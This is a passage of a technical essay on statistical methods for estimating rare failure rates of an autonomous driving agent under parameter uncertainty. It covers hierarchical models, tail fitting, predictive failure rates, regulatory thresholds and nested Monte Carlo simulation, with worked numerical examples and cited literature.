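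Zhang and Sun account for correlated errors by modeling them as a Gaussian process, a random function with a fitted correlation time. An analyst using the bootstrap can instead resample whole trips or long blocks, which keeps the correlation within each one.

### Sites, seasons and drivers that differ

The error from pooling data across sites that differ is harder to notice, because a longer log makes the fitted parameters look more certain. Suppose half the cut-ins happen at sites where the mean severity is 0.8m and half at sites where it is 1.2m. The pooled average is m, so the plug-in estimate is one failure per million. The actual rates are 0.03 per million at the mild sites and 10 per million at the severe ones, which average to 5 per million. As the pooled log grows, the estimate settles on one per million instead of five. Mullins and Mahadevan describe the same problem in tests of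 several specimens. Forcing one parameter value on all of them tends to understate the variability, and more data makes this worse.

Fitting each site separately avoids the error but leaves sites with short logs almost undetermined. A hierarchical model is a compromise, in which each site has its own parameter and all of these come from a shared population:

ln θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²), and severities at site j ~ Exponential with mean θ_j.

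The analyst estimates μ, τ and every θ_j together. If m_j is the average of n_j events at site j, the estimate of ln θ_j is approximately a weighted average of ln m_j, with weight n_j, and μ, with weight 1/τ². When τ is 0.2, μ has the same weight as 25 events. The site's own data then get 44% of the weight at a site with 20 events and 98% at a site with 1,000. Seasons or drivers can take the place of sites. Zhang and Sun use this structure for drivers, each of whom appears only in a short trajectory.

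Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a two-step method for estimating the frequency of turbine trips at a nuclear power plant. They first use the records of similar plants to get a curve for how the frequency varies between plants, then use that curve as the prior for the plant in question.

For a site with no log, the analyst has only the population distribution. Even if μ and τ were known exactly, the logarithm of the failure rate at that site would have a standard deviation of 13.8 × 0.2, or about 2.8. Data from other sites cannot reduce this uncertainty, so a manufacturer moving into a new city needs a log from that city to narrow it.

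### Parameters that depend on each other

Parameters fitted to the same dataset usually have correlated errors. Suppose two parameters each contribute a standard error of 1 to ln P. If these contributions are independent, the 95% limits on P lie a factor of 16 above and below the estimate. With a correlation of 0.8 the factor is 41, and with −0.8 it is 3.5. Drawing each parameter separately from its own distribution ignores the correlation, so it always gives a factor of 16.

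The remedy is to keep each posterior sample or bootstrap refit as a complete parameter vector, without mixing components from different samples. In a hierarchical model, the parameters can also vary together across the population. Zhang and Sun therefore use a full covariance matrix across the driver population for the formula's five parameters, which include desired speed, time headway and comfortable braking. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) also uses such a matrix, and explains that its prior also determines where the model falls between complete pooling and no pooling.

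When the parameters' distributions are estimated from separate datasets, the dependence between the parameters may also be unknown. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) gives an example with two lognormal quantities. If they are independent, their product exceeds 14 in 6.5% of cases, but if their dependence is unknown, the frequency could be anything from zero to 25%. Measuring the correlation does not determine this frequency, because many joint distributions have the same correlation.

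### The tail and the choice of family

For a closer fit where failures occur, *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (2019) recommends a separate model for the tail, usually a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the values above a high threshold u. The probability of exceeding b is then

P(X > b) = P(X > u) · (1 + ξ(b − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ a shape parameter. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, and larger values make it heavier.

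This method uses only the largest events, which makes its estimates less precise. In the exponential example with 1,000 events and u = 3m, about 50 values exceed the threshold, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.14. If the estimate of ξ is one standard error too high, with the same average excess over u, the failure rate rises from 1 to about 35 per million. If it is one standard error too low, the distribution ends before it reaches b, and the failure rate is zero. The exponential family gives a 95% interval of 0.43 to 2.4 per million from the same log only because it assumes ξ = 0.

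When several families are plausible, the analyst can assign probabilities to them as well. For family M_j with parameters θ_j,

p(M_j | D) ∝ p(M_j) ∫ p(D | θ_j, M_j) p(θ_j | M_j) dθ_j.

The integral, called the evidence, averages the likelihood over the prior for that family's parameters. Nannapaneni and Mahadevan (2016), in *Reliability analysis under epistemic uncertainty*, use this kind of averaging when sparse data leave the family, its parameters and the correlations all uncertain.

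Small datasets give little basis for choosing between families of probability distributions. Zhang and Shields compared seven families on 10 yield strengths drawn from a lognormal distribution. With flat parameter priors, the families' weights ranged from 10% to 18%, and the lognormal ranked third. Replacing the flat priors with ones based on 13 old tests moved the Weibull from last place to first. Zhang and Shields carry every plausible family through the calculation separately, because averaging the results would hide how much they differ.

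A family that the data have almost ruled out can still supply half of the estimated failure rate, so the analyst should report its contribution separately. In the exponential example, the earlier generalised Pareto alternative has the same mean as the exponential but gives 92 failures per million. If the two families start with equal weights and the exponential is true, the Pareto typically still has a weight of about 40% after 100 events, and the average over the two families is 38 per million. Its weight falls to 1% only after about 1,200 events, and even then it nearly doubles the average compared with using the exponential alone.

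### What a probability of a failure rate means

The posterior for θ gives a probability distribution for P(θ), which is itself a probability. Kaplan and Garrick remove the apparent circularity by calling the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, a "frequency" and using "probability" for a degree of belief. On their scale, giving a statement a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

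P(θ) is a frequency, the share of episodes that would end in failure if the agent ran millions of them under the same conditions. The second-order probability, which Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency", is a degree of belief about that share. With 100 logged events, for example, the analyst can say there is a 2.5% probability that the agent fails more than 13 times per million episodes. This does not mean that the agent's failure rate varies, or that 2.5% of agents fail that often.

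Hierarchical models need a further distinction. *Is probability of frequency too narrow?*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, extends the scheme to cases such as a frequency of frequency. The spread of failure rates across sites is an example, because it would remain even if every site's rate were known exactly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that discussions of uncertainty in machine learning are incoherent partly because they use two labels for too many distinct quantities. It is safer to say exactly what a distribution describes, such as "failure rates across sites" or "belief about the rate at this site".

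### The objection that ignorance is not a distribution

Ferson objects to describing ignorance in this way. In his simplest problem, one quantity lies between 0.2 and 0.4, another between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known. Their product therefore lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third of the 55 people who answered this question on a risk-analysis mailing list proposed a probabilistic method instead, mostly using uniform distributions. Uniform distributions make central values of the product more probable than extreme ones, although nothing in the problem supports this. In another example, a uniform distribution over a range puts the frequency of a low outcome at about 15%, when it could be as high as 50%. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, extend the objection to second-order simulation, which they say often needs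 unjustified assumptions.

The same problem arises in the exponential example. If the analyst knows only that the mean severity lies between m/2 and 2m, a uniform distribution over the mean gives a probability of two thirds that the mean exceeds m. A uniform distribution over the rate λ gives one third, although it is meant to represent the same lack of knowledge.

Bayesians answer that a decision still has to be made, and that probability is the consistent way to reason about what is unknown. Kaplan and Garrick argue that an analyst needs probability precisely when data are lacking, because with plenty of data the frequencies would be enough. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) call probability the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and add that problems of this kind are unrepresentative, since real experts can usually give more than two endpoints. However, Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) concede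 that a few statements from an expert do not determine a unique distribution, and that the usual practice of fitting a convenient family ignores all the other distributions consistent with those statements. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, surveyed probabilistic, interval and fuzzy methods and favoured the Bayesian framework, partly because it can keep variability and ignorance separate.

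Ferson allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single fixed number, such as θ in an analysis of one site. His objection is stronger when the unknown quantity varies from episode to episode, because the uniform distribution then becomes a claim about how often each value occurs. The Bayesian reply leaves the choice of prior open. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same distribution, but with 20 events the two flat priors give medians that differ by a factor of four. With 1,000 events the difference is under 3%, and the dispute has little practical effect unless the distribution family is also in doubt. With no log, the posterior is the prior, and an analyst who cannot defend one prior over another should report the range.

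## Averaging the failure rate over the posterior

An analyst who can defend a posterior for θ can turn it into a single failure rate by averaging. The predictive failure rate is the mean of the conditional failure rate over the posterior:

P̄ = E[P(θ) | D] = ∫ P(θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

The averaged failure rate is the probability that the next episode ends in failure, given the log and the prior. In *Evaluation of the Structural Reliability under Imperfect Knowledge of Distribution Parameters*, Li, Zhao and Lu (2020) call it the overall probability of failure. Beck and Zuev mention the name "robust" rare-event probability, meaning robust to uncertainty about the model.

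### The average in the exponential example

With the prior proportional to 1/θ, averaging the failure rate over the gamma posterior for λ = 1/θ gives

P̄ = ∫ exp(−bλ) · (nm)ⁿ λⁿ⁻¹ exp(−nmλ) / Γ(n) dλ.

The two exponentials combine into exp(−(nm + b)λ), and the integral of λⁿ⁻¹ exp(−(nm + b)λ) is Γ(n)/(nm + b)ⁿ. This leaves

P̄ = (nm/(nm + b))ⁿ = (1 + 13.8/n)⁻ⁿ.

The plug-in estimate is one in a million for every n. The table gives the predictive rate, calculated with the unrounded multiplier 13.8155, and shows how much of it comes from the upper end of the posterior.

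| Logged events | Predictive rate (per million) | Probability that the true rate is higher | Share of the average from the highest 5% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 14% | 72% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 27% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 42% | 11% |

With 20 events, the average failure rate is about 20 times the posterior median of 1.3 per million. Most of the average comes from improbable values of θ that would make failures hundreds of times more frequent. The average also depends on the prior. With the same 20 events, a flat prior over the mean gives 46 per million, and a flat prior over λ gives 16 per million.

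### Why the average usually exceeds the plug-in value

The failure rate is 3.6 per million at 10% above the fitted mean and 0.22 per million at 10% below it. These rates average 1.9 per million, nearly twice the rate of one per million at the fitted mean, even though the errors in the mean cancel. The true rate can be much higher than the estimate if the fit underestimates the severity, but at most one per million lower if the fit overestimates it, because a rate can't be negative.

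The predictive rate exceeds the plug-in estimate for any threshold and any length of log. This follows from Jensen's inequality: if a function curves upward, its average over a distribution is at least as large as its value at the distribution's mean. The function exp(−bλ) curves upward, and the posterior mean of λ is 1/m. The predictive rate is the function's average over the posterior, and the plug-in estimate is its value at the posterior mean.

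The gap depends on the curvature and on the width of the posterior. For long logs, the relative gap is approximately (ln(1/P))²/(2n). With 1,000 events, averaging adds about 10% to a rate of one in a million and 24% to a rate of one in a billion. *Including Epistemic Uncertainty in Engineering Decision Making* also finds that, in engineering design, the increase is largest when data are scarce or the target probability is very low.

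Rare failures usually lie in the tail of the disturbance model, where the failure rate is convex in the parameters, so its average over the posterior is higher than the plug-in value. The average can fall below the plug-in value where the failure rate is concave.

### One simulated episode per parameter value

When P(θ) has to be simulated, the definition seems to require two loops, an outer one over θ and an inner one that estimates P(θ) at each value. Changing the order of integration removes the second loop:

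P̄ = ∫ 1{x ∈ F} p̃(x) dx, where p̃(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

The function p̃ is the predictive density, the density of the next disturbance sequence given only the log and the prior. Sampling from it takes two draws, so the whole calculation is:

1. Draw θ from the posterior, as a complete parameter vector.
2. Draw the whole disturbance sequence from p(x | θ), using that θ at every step.
3. Simulate the episode once and record whether it fails.
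4. Repeat N times and divide the number of failures by N.

Chabridon (2020), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Management in Rare Event Probability Estimation*, calls this the augmented approach because θ becomes an additional random input. In his comparison, the nested approach had the smaller variance, but the augmented approach needs only a single simulation budget. Nannapaneni and Mahadevan also use a single loop, with an auxiliary variable that represents both kinds of uncertainty at one level. *Efficient reliability analysis based on Bayesian framework* adopts the posterior predictive approach to avoid nested computation.

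Each run fails with probability P̄. With 20 logged events, plain Monte Carlo needs 3.6 million runs to estimate P̄ with a 10% error, compared with 100 million for the plug-in estimate. It needs fewer runs only because P̄ is higher than the plug-in failure rate.

The posterior sample must also be large enough. Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a finite list of θ values, and if the list contains too few dangerous ones, simulating more episodes from it will not correct the estimate. In the exponential example, keeping this error to 10% takes about 340 independent posterior draws with 100 events and about 3,800 draws with 20 events.

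### Keeping θ fixed through the episode

The parameter θ has one value throughout the episode, but it is easy to redraw it at every time step by mistake, since the simulator draws a new disturbance at every step. If the analyst has underestimated the average severity of cut-ins, both the first and the tenth cut-in of the trip will tend to be worse than expected. Redrawing θ at every step lets a high value at one step cancel a low value at the next.

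Suppose an episode contains k independent cut-ins and the agent fails only if every one of them exceeds b/k. The conditional failure rate is still exp(−b/θ), so the predictive rate with 20 logged events is still 27 per million. Redrawing θ for each cut-in gives instead

[(1 + 13.8/(kn))⁻ⁿ]ᵏ = (1 + 13.8/(kn))⁻ᵏⁿ,

which is the predictive rate for a log k times as long. The result is 7.0 per million with two cut-ins and 1.6 with ten. With many time steps, the mistake removes nearly all of the parameter uncertainty and returns the plug-in estimate.

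Drawing a fresh θ for each simulated episode is correct because each run is a separate sample of what the next real episode could be like, and the average estimates only that episode's failure probability. Calculations about many real episodes must account for the fact that they all share the same θ. With 100 logged events, the predictive rate gives an expected 2.4 failures in a million episodes. Treating the episodes as independent at that rate gives a 91% chance of at least one failure. Holding θ fixed across all million episodes and then averaging over the posterior gives 61%, because the failures are concentrated in the cases where θ is high.

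Earthquake engineers met this problem when calculating how often a building collapses. The ground motion changes with each earthquake, but the building's uncertain properties stay the same, and engineers call such properties non-ergodic. Der Kiureghian (2005), in *Non-ergodicity and PEER's framework formula*, examined a widely used formula for the annual rate at which a performance measure exceeds a threshold. Beck (2024), in *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, says that engineers should test each sample of the building's parameters against the entire set of ground motions. Beck, Bosse and Rodrigues (2022), in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, note that the error from treating these properties as new in each earthquake is negligible for small annual collapse rates but could be significant when engineers add up the rates over a building's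 lifetime. Likewise, the error for an agent is small over a few episodes with a tiny failure rate but large over the life of a fleet.

### Aiming importance sampling at the predictive distribution

For importance sampling, the analyst can keep the sampling density q and weight each failure by p̃(x)/q(x) instead of p(x | θ)/q(x). If p̃ has no formula, the analyst estimates it by averaging p(x | θ) over the posterior draws, which takes no additional simulation. When x is a sequence of independent disturbances, the analyst must multiply the densities over the time steps for each draw before averaging over the draws, because averaging first is equivalent to redrawing θ at every step.

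In the exponential example, the predictive distribution is a Pareto distribution, with P(X > x) = (1 + x/(nm))⁻ⁿ. Its tail falls off more slowly than that of any exponential. The earlier sampler, which draws X from an exponential distribution with mean b, still works well in practice. With 20 logged events, it reaches a 10% error in about 1,050 runs, compared with 1,850 for the plug-in estimate. Strictly, the variance of its estimate is infinite, because an exponential q eventually becomes too small compared with the Pareto tail. Here, q becomes too small only at severities more than a hundred times the threshold, which no actual run would produce. A q with a heavier tail avoids the problem.

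The analyst can also sample θ and x together, and should then bias the sampling of both towards failure. Drawing θ from the posterior and applying importance sampling only to x leaves dangerous values of θ as rare in the sample as they are in the posterior. With 20 events, even a perfect sampler for x at each θ would need about 3,800 runs for a 10% error. The ideal sampling density is the joint distribution of θ and x given that the episode fails. In the example, the mean severity among failing pairs is around 1.7m, far above the fitted value. Chabridon combines the augmented approach with adaptive importance sampling and with subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Both methods can move θ and x towards failure together.

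### Thresholds set from a log

The predictive rate depends on a prior, which a regulator may not accept. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, derive the same formula without a prior. They consider a designer who sets a failure threshold to keep the probability of failure at a small target α, such as an insurer choosing how much capital to hold or a water authority choosing the height of a dyke. The designer fits a distribution to n past observations and sets the threshold at the corresponding percentile of the fitted distribution, as if the fit were exact.

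Some designers will draw a mild log and set the threshold too low, while others will set it too high. For exponential losses, the average failure frequency over all the logs that could have arisen is

(1 + ln(1/α)/n)⁻ⁿ.

Suppose many manufacturers each had 20 logged events and, aiming at one failure per million episodes, built agents to withstand 13.8 times their logged average. Their agents would fail 27 times per million episodes on average. This equals the predictive rate from the exponential example, although here the true mean is fixed and the logs vary. Gerrard and Tsanakas's main example is the European rule that an insurer may have at most a 0.5% chance of insolvency in a year. With ten exponential observations, the actual chance is 1.4%.

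The table shows their results for a target of one failure in a thousand. For the Weibull distribution, they compared maximum likelihood with a method based on probability-weighted moments, which are averages that weight each observation by its rank.

| Distribution and fitting method | 10 observations | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, or Pareto with one unknown parameter | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
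| Normal or lognormal | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Weibull, probability-weighted moments | 12.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Weibull, maximum likelihood | 32.4 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

None of these figures depends on the true parameters. If every loss were twice as large, the fitted scale, the threshold and the next loss would all double, so the next loss would exceed the threshold exactly as often. The argument holds for location-scale families, whose members differ only by a shift and a stretch. It also holds for transformed location-scale families, which become location-scale when a fixed increasing function is applied to the variable. The lognormal is one, because its logarithm is normal. A designer can therefore calculate the excess in advance from only the family, the fitting method and n.

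A heavy tail does not by itself increase the excess. The exponential of an exponential variable has a Pareto distribution, so the exponential and Pareto distributions share a row of the table despite their very different tails. An additional unknown parameter increases the excess. With ten observations, a normal distribution gives 5.7 failures per thousand if its mean is known and 10.4 if it is unknown. The generalised Pareto tail from the previous section belongs to these families only if one of its two parameters is known, so its excess can't be read from the table when both are unknown.

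Gerrard and Tsanakas give two corrections. The first is to aim at a stricter nominal target, which for exponential losses is

α* = exp(−n(α^(−1/n) − 1)).

To achieve one failure per million with 100 events, the designer must aim at 0.37 per million, which raises the threshold from 13.8m to 14.8m. With 20 events, the nominal target is about one in 440 million and the threshold is 19.9m. The second correction keeps the original target but takes the percentile from the predictive distribution. With the prior proportional to 1/θ, this gives the same thresholds, and the average failure frequency equals the target. The proof covers all transformed location-scale families, with a prior proportional to one over the scale parameter. With other priors, the average frequency differs from the target. For 20 exponential events and a target of one per million, it is 0.48 per million with a flat prior over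 the mean and 1.9 per million with a flat prior over λ.

They prefer the predictive distribution for practical reasons. A regulator using the stricter target would have to know every company's distribution and sample size, and would appear to treat companies unequally. With the predictive distribution, the regulator sets one target for all companies and each company does its own calculation.

The results assume that the distribution family is known, that the observations are independent of one another and of the future loss, and that the process producing them does not change. Traffic logs can violate each of these assumptions. Gerrard and Tsanakas say their figures may be a best case, since uncertainty about the family would add failures. They also warn that companies sharing data share its errors, so their failures become correlated. Even so, in their example with two exponential portfolios,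 pooling the data never raised the chance that both would fail.

Plug-in estimates are not too low on average if the agent's threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the log. For example, if the true rate is one per million, the plug-in estimate averages 2.0 per million over repeated logs of 100 events, because logs that happen to be severe give very high estimates. The predictive rate averages even higher. The excess failures arise when the log influences which agent is built or approved, since a mild log then leads to a weaker agent. This happens when a manufacturer tunes its agent until the estimate meets a limit.

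### The predictive reliability index

Structural engineers often replace a small failure probability P with the reliability index β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A failure probability of one in a million corresponds to β = 4.75, and a larger index means a safer structure. *Analysis of structural reliability under parameter uncertainties* (Der Kiureghian, 2008) uses the term "predictive reliability index" for the measure that includes parameter uncertainty and derives a simple approximation for it.

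The index is convenient because it varies much less with θ than P does, so a normal distribution often describes its uncertainty well. If β(θ) is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the average of Φ(−β(θ)) is exactly Φ(−β̃), with

β̃ = μ/√(1 + σ²).

The quick check supplies both μ and σ. μ is the index of the plug-in estimate, and σ is the standard error of ln P multiplied by P/φ(μ), where φ is the standard normal density. For a rate of one in a million, P/φ(μ) is 0.202. With 100 events, the standard error of ln P is 1.38, so σ is 0.28, β̃ is 4.58 and the predictive rate is 2.3 per million. With 20 events, the predictive rate is 28 per million. The exact values are 2.4 and 27 per million. Treating ln P as normal instead would give 2.6 and 118 per million, so the log scale, which worked well for intervals, is a poor choice for averaging when there are few events.

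Earlier approximations were designed for structures whose P(θ) is slow to compute. Li, Zhao and Lu describe a 1992 method by Zhao and Jiang, which adds an auxiliary variable to the standard first-order calculation, and a 1996 method by Hong, which replaces the distribution of θ with a few weighted points. Five values for each of eight parameters would make 390,625 points, so Li, Zhao and Lu vary one parameter at a time and add up the effects. This takes about 40 evaluations but leaves out interactions between parameters.

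They tested this on a concrete bridge with eight uncertain parameters: the means and standard deviations of the concrete strength, the loss of steel strength and two loads. Their approximation gave an average failure probability of 1.00 in a million, and a Monte Carlo calculation with a million samples gave 1.05 in a million. With the parameters fixed at the means of their own distributions, the probability is 0.59 in a million, so averaging raised it by a factor of about 1.7. They instead compare the average with a probability of 0.046 in a million, which suggests a twentyfold effect, but that figure uses different central values for the parameters as well as ignoring their uncertainty. Comparing an average with a plug-in estimate isolates the effect of parameter uncertainty only if both use the same central values.

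### What the average hides

Suppose two agents both have a predictive rate of 27 per million. The first has such a long log that its rate is known almost exactly. The second has the 20-event log of the exponential example, so its rate is probably below 2 per million but has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 218. The two are equivalent to someone who must decide today and cares only about the expected number of failures. The difference matters to anyone who can wait, because another thousand logged events would leave the first agent's rate at 27 but would probably show that the second agent is much safer than that, with a small chance of showing that it is far more dangerous.

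The average may even be a rate that nobody considers likely. In *An Efficient Reliability Analysis Method under Hybrid Uncertainty for High-Dimensional Problems*, Zhang, Li and Zhao construct an artificial problem in which an unknown mean lies near one of two values, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. With the other parameters at their central values, the failure rate is about 1.3 per million in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The average over all the parameters is 1.09 per million, and the 90th percentile is 2.28. The average alone does not show that there are two cases, or that learning which one is true could change the estimate more than tenfold.

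In *A practical framework for failure probability assessment under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues object that the mean failure probability combines the variability of the world with the analyst's lack of knowledge. They recommend obtaining the full distribution of the failure probability. In their journal article on the same subject, they allow the analyst to use the posterior mean of the parameters once there are enough data and the posterior is narrow. For rare failures, the posterior of P(θ) should also be narrow, not only the posterior of θ.

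Der Kiureghian (2001), in *Analysis of Structural Reliability under Model and Statistical Uncertainties*, derives point, predictive and bound estimates, and uses the bounds to show the effect of limited knowledge explicitly. The one-loop simulation cannot produce such bounds because it runs only one episode for each θ, and whether the agent failed in that episode gives almost no information about P(θ).

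## Finding the spread of the failure rate with nested Monte Carlo

To see how much P(θ) varies across the posterior, the analyst has to run many episodes instead of one at each value of θ. This method is called nested Monte Carlo because one simulation runs inside another. Banks use it to measure risk. An outer simulation draws a possible state of the markets, and an inner one estimates what a portfolio would then be worth. Much of the theory about the method's errors comes from work on this financial use.

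### The two loops

The algorithm is short:

1. Draw K values θ₁, …, θ_K from the posterior, each as a complete parameter vector.
2. For each θ_i, hold it fixed, simulate N episodes with disturbances from p(x | θ_i), and record the estimated failure rate P̂_i and its standard error.
3. Sort the K estimates.

A histogram of the estimates approximates the second-order distribution of P(θ). The share of estimates above a limit approximates the probability that the failure rate exceeds that limit. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Smooth Nested Simulation*, use the 5% and 95% quantiles as the ends of a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the quantity with 90% posterior probability.

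The exponential example needs no simulation, so it shows what an exact calculation would produce. The table gives rates per million episodes, calculated with the prior proportional to 1/θ and the unrounded multiplier 13.8155.

| Logged events | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability that the rate exceeds 10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.004 | 1.3 | 106 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 9 | 4% |
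| 1,000 | 0.48 | 1.005 | 2.0 | practically zero |

With 100 events, the central 90% of the distribution therefore runs from about 0.1 to 9 failures per million. If a regulator set a limit of 10 per million, there would be a 4% probability that the agent's failure rate exceeds it.

### Noise from the inner loop

The variance decomposition from the quick check also applies to the estimates P̂_i, whose variance is the true spread plus the average simulation variance:

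Var(P̂) = Var[P(θ)] + E[P(θ)(1 − P(θ))]/N.

Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, describe the effect of the noise as a mean-preserving spread, which widens the distribution without changing its average. The estimated probability of exceeding a high limit is then usually too large, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/N. In an all-Gaussian example from their talk *Nested Simulation* (2008), the noise adds σ²/N to the variance of the portfolio's loss, where σ² is the variance of one inner run.

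Rare failures make the problem much worse. The next table shows results for the exponential example with 100 logged events and plain Monte Carlo in the inner loop.

| Episodes per draw of θ | Draws with no failure | Standard deviation of the estimates (per million) | Share of estimates above 9 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98% | 16 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 83% | 6.6 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | 4.7 | 5% |
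| Exact values of P(θ) | – | 4.4 | 5% |

With 10,000 episodes per draw, the standard deviation is almost four times too large, yet the 5th and 95th percentiles are both zero. The few draws with any failures give estimates of at least 100 per million. With a million episodes per draw, the standard deviation is only 6% too large and the 95th percentile is about right. The 5th percentile is still zero because it comes from values of θ where failures are rarest.

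The estimates can also take only certain values. With 100,000 episodes they are multiples of 10 per million, so 17% of them exceed a limit of 9 per million but only 4% exceed a limit of 11. The true probabilities that the failure rate exceeds these limits are 5% and 3.5%. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) reports the same effect in a model of a cancer clinic that gives chemotherapy only to patients whose simulated chance of success exceeds a threshold. Each simulated treatment either succeeds or fails, and the error in the estimated number of patients treated fluctuated with the number of inner runs.

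At about 100 million plain episodes for each estimate with a 10% error, 1,000 draws of θ would take 100 billion.

### Rare-event estimators in the inner loop

The inner loop can use any method that estimates P(θ) for a fixed θ, including the two that Chabridon uses, subset simulation and adaptive importance sampling.

In the exponential example, the earlier importance sampler needs 1,850 runs for a 10% error at the fitted mean, about 1,550 at the 95th percentile of the failure rate and 2,170 at the 5th. An analyst can therefore use the same sampler for every θ, drawing new samples each time and computing the likelihood ratio with the current θ.

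The inner loop does not need 10% accuracy here. With 100 logged events, the posterior standard deviation of ln P is 1.38, so the true rates differ by large factors and a moderate error in each estimate adds little to the spread. About 200 runs per draw give an inner error of 30%, which raises the 95th percentile by roughly 1% and lowers the 5th by about 11%. Gordy and Juneja likewise found that a fairly small inner sample can be enough, particularly for portfolios with many positions. With a longer log, the true spread is narrower, so the inner estimates have to be more accurate.

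A driving simulator needs a more elaborate sampler. Delecki and colleagues train neural networks that set the mean and covariance of the next disturbance from the current state. Because almost all early trajectories are safe, they replace the sharp boundary between failure and success with a smooth curve during training, so that near misses also guide the search. The final estimate uses the true boundary. Training from scratch for each of 1,000 parameter values would take a lot of computation, but an analyst could start from the sampler trained at a nearby θ.

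### Dividing the runs between the loops

More outer draws make the quantiles steadier, while more inner runs reduce their bias. Liu and Zhang (2024), in *A Tutorial on Nested Simulation*, summarise the standard result. The bias is about A/N and the variance about C/K, where A and C depend on the problem. If the total number of runs is R = KN, the mean squared error A²/N² + C/K is smallest at

N = (2A²R/C)^(1/3).

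The inner sample size N should thus grow with the cube root of the budget, and the outer sample size K with its two-thirds power. With eight times as many runs, an analyst would double N and quadruple K.

In the exponential example, we estimate the logarithm of the 95th percentile, using 100 logged events and the importance sampler. This makes A about 2.8 and C about 6.8. The table shows how well different divisions of 200,000 runs perform.

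| Inner runs per draw | Outer draws | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,500 | 3.6% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1.4% | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 26% | 26% |

Estimating each rate to within 10% before moving to the next θ, as in the last row, wastes most of the budget. The best way to divide the budget between values of θ and inner runs depends on what the analyst wants to report. The 5th percentile is more sensitive to inner noise, and the formula gives about 270 inner runs for it.

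These formulas hold for large budgets. In a test problem of Rainforth and colleagues, the number of outer draws should in theory have been proportional to the budget's two-thirds power, but the best exponent in practice was about 0.5 for a thousand runs in total and 0.6 for ten million. With ten million runs, an exponent of 0.6 gives roughly 16,000 outer draws with 630 inner runs each, while two-thirds gives 46,000 with 215. Liu and Zhang describe a method that estimates A and C by bootstrapping a pilot run, whose simulations can also be used in the final estimate.

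Rainforth and colleagues show that if the number of inner simulations, N, stays fixed, adding outer draws makes the estimate converge to the wrong value. The predictive failure rate is an exception because it is an average, so the inner errors cancel.

### Spending fewer runs where θ is clearly safe

If the analyst only wants the probability that the rate exceeds a limit, most values of θ need little simulation. An estimate with a large error still falls on the correct side of the limit if the true rate is far from it. Giles and Haji-Ali (2018), in *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation*, derive a simple rule for the number of inner runs:

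N ≈ c²σ²/d²,

where d is the distance between P(θ) and the limit, σ is the standard deviation of a single run, and c sets the confidence level. In practice the analyst estimates d and σ from a first small batch, and caps N so that values of θ very close to the limit do not use up the budget. With a limit of 10 per million and c = 3, the importance sampler needs about 150 runs where the rate is 5 per million and 2,300 where it is 8.

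Giles and Haji-Ali combine this rule with multilevel Monte Carlo. The analyst makes a first estimate from many θ values with few inner runs each, then estimates the correction from doubling the inner sample, then the correction from doubling it again. Each correction needs fewer θ values than the last, because the two estimates it compares usually fall on the same side of the limit. Halving the error takes 8 times the computation with plain nesting, 5.7 times with either adaptive or multilevel sampling alone, and slightly more than 4 times with both, which is nearly as good as ordinary Monte Carlo.

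These rates apply to very small errors, and the practical gain can be modest. *Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations* (2025) found that the best number of levels for estimating an exceedance probability was at most two or three for most practical budgets, and that a weighted multilevel method typically beat plain nesting only with a large budget.

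The difficulty comes from the jump at the limit, where a tiny error in P̂ changes the answer from no to yes. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation*, smooth out the jump by integrating over one of the outer variables before sampling the rest. With a single parameter, this integration can replace the outer loop. In the exponential example, the failure rate rises with θ and reaches 10 per million at θ = 1.2m, so the probability that the rate exceeds 10 per million is the posterior probability that θ exceeds 1.2m, which is 4%. The analyst needs accurate simulation only near θ = 1.2m.

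Another approach fits a curve to the noisy estimates as a function of θ, so that the estimate at each draw also uses runs from neighbouring draws. Liu and Zhang review several versions. Least-squares regression works even with one inner run per draw, but its error can't shrink below the misfit of the chosen curve. Kernel smoothing, which averages nearby estimates, avoids that limit. It converges as fast as ordinary Monte Carlo when θ has one or two parameters, but more slowly when it has more. Liu and Zhang also describe reusing one set of inner runs for every θ, which removes the inner loop.

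### Checking the result

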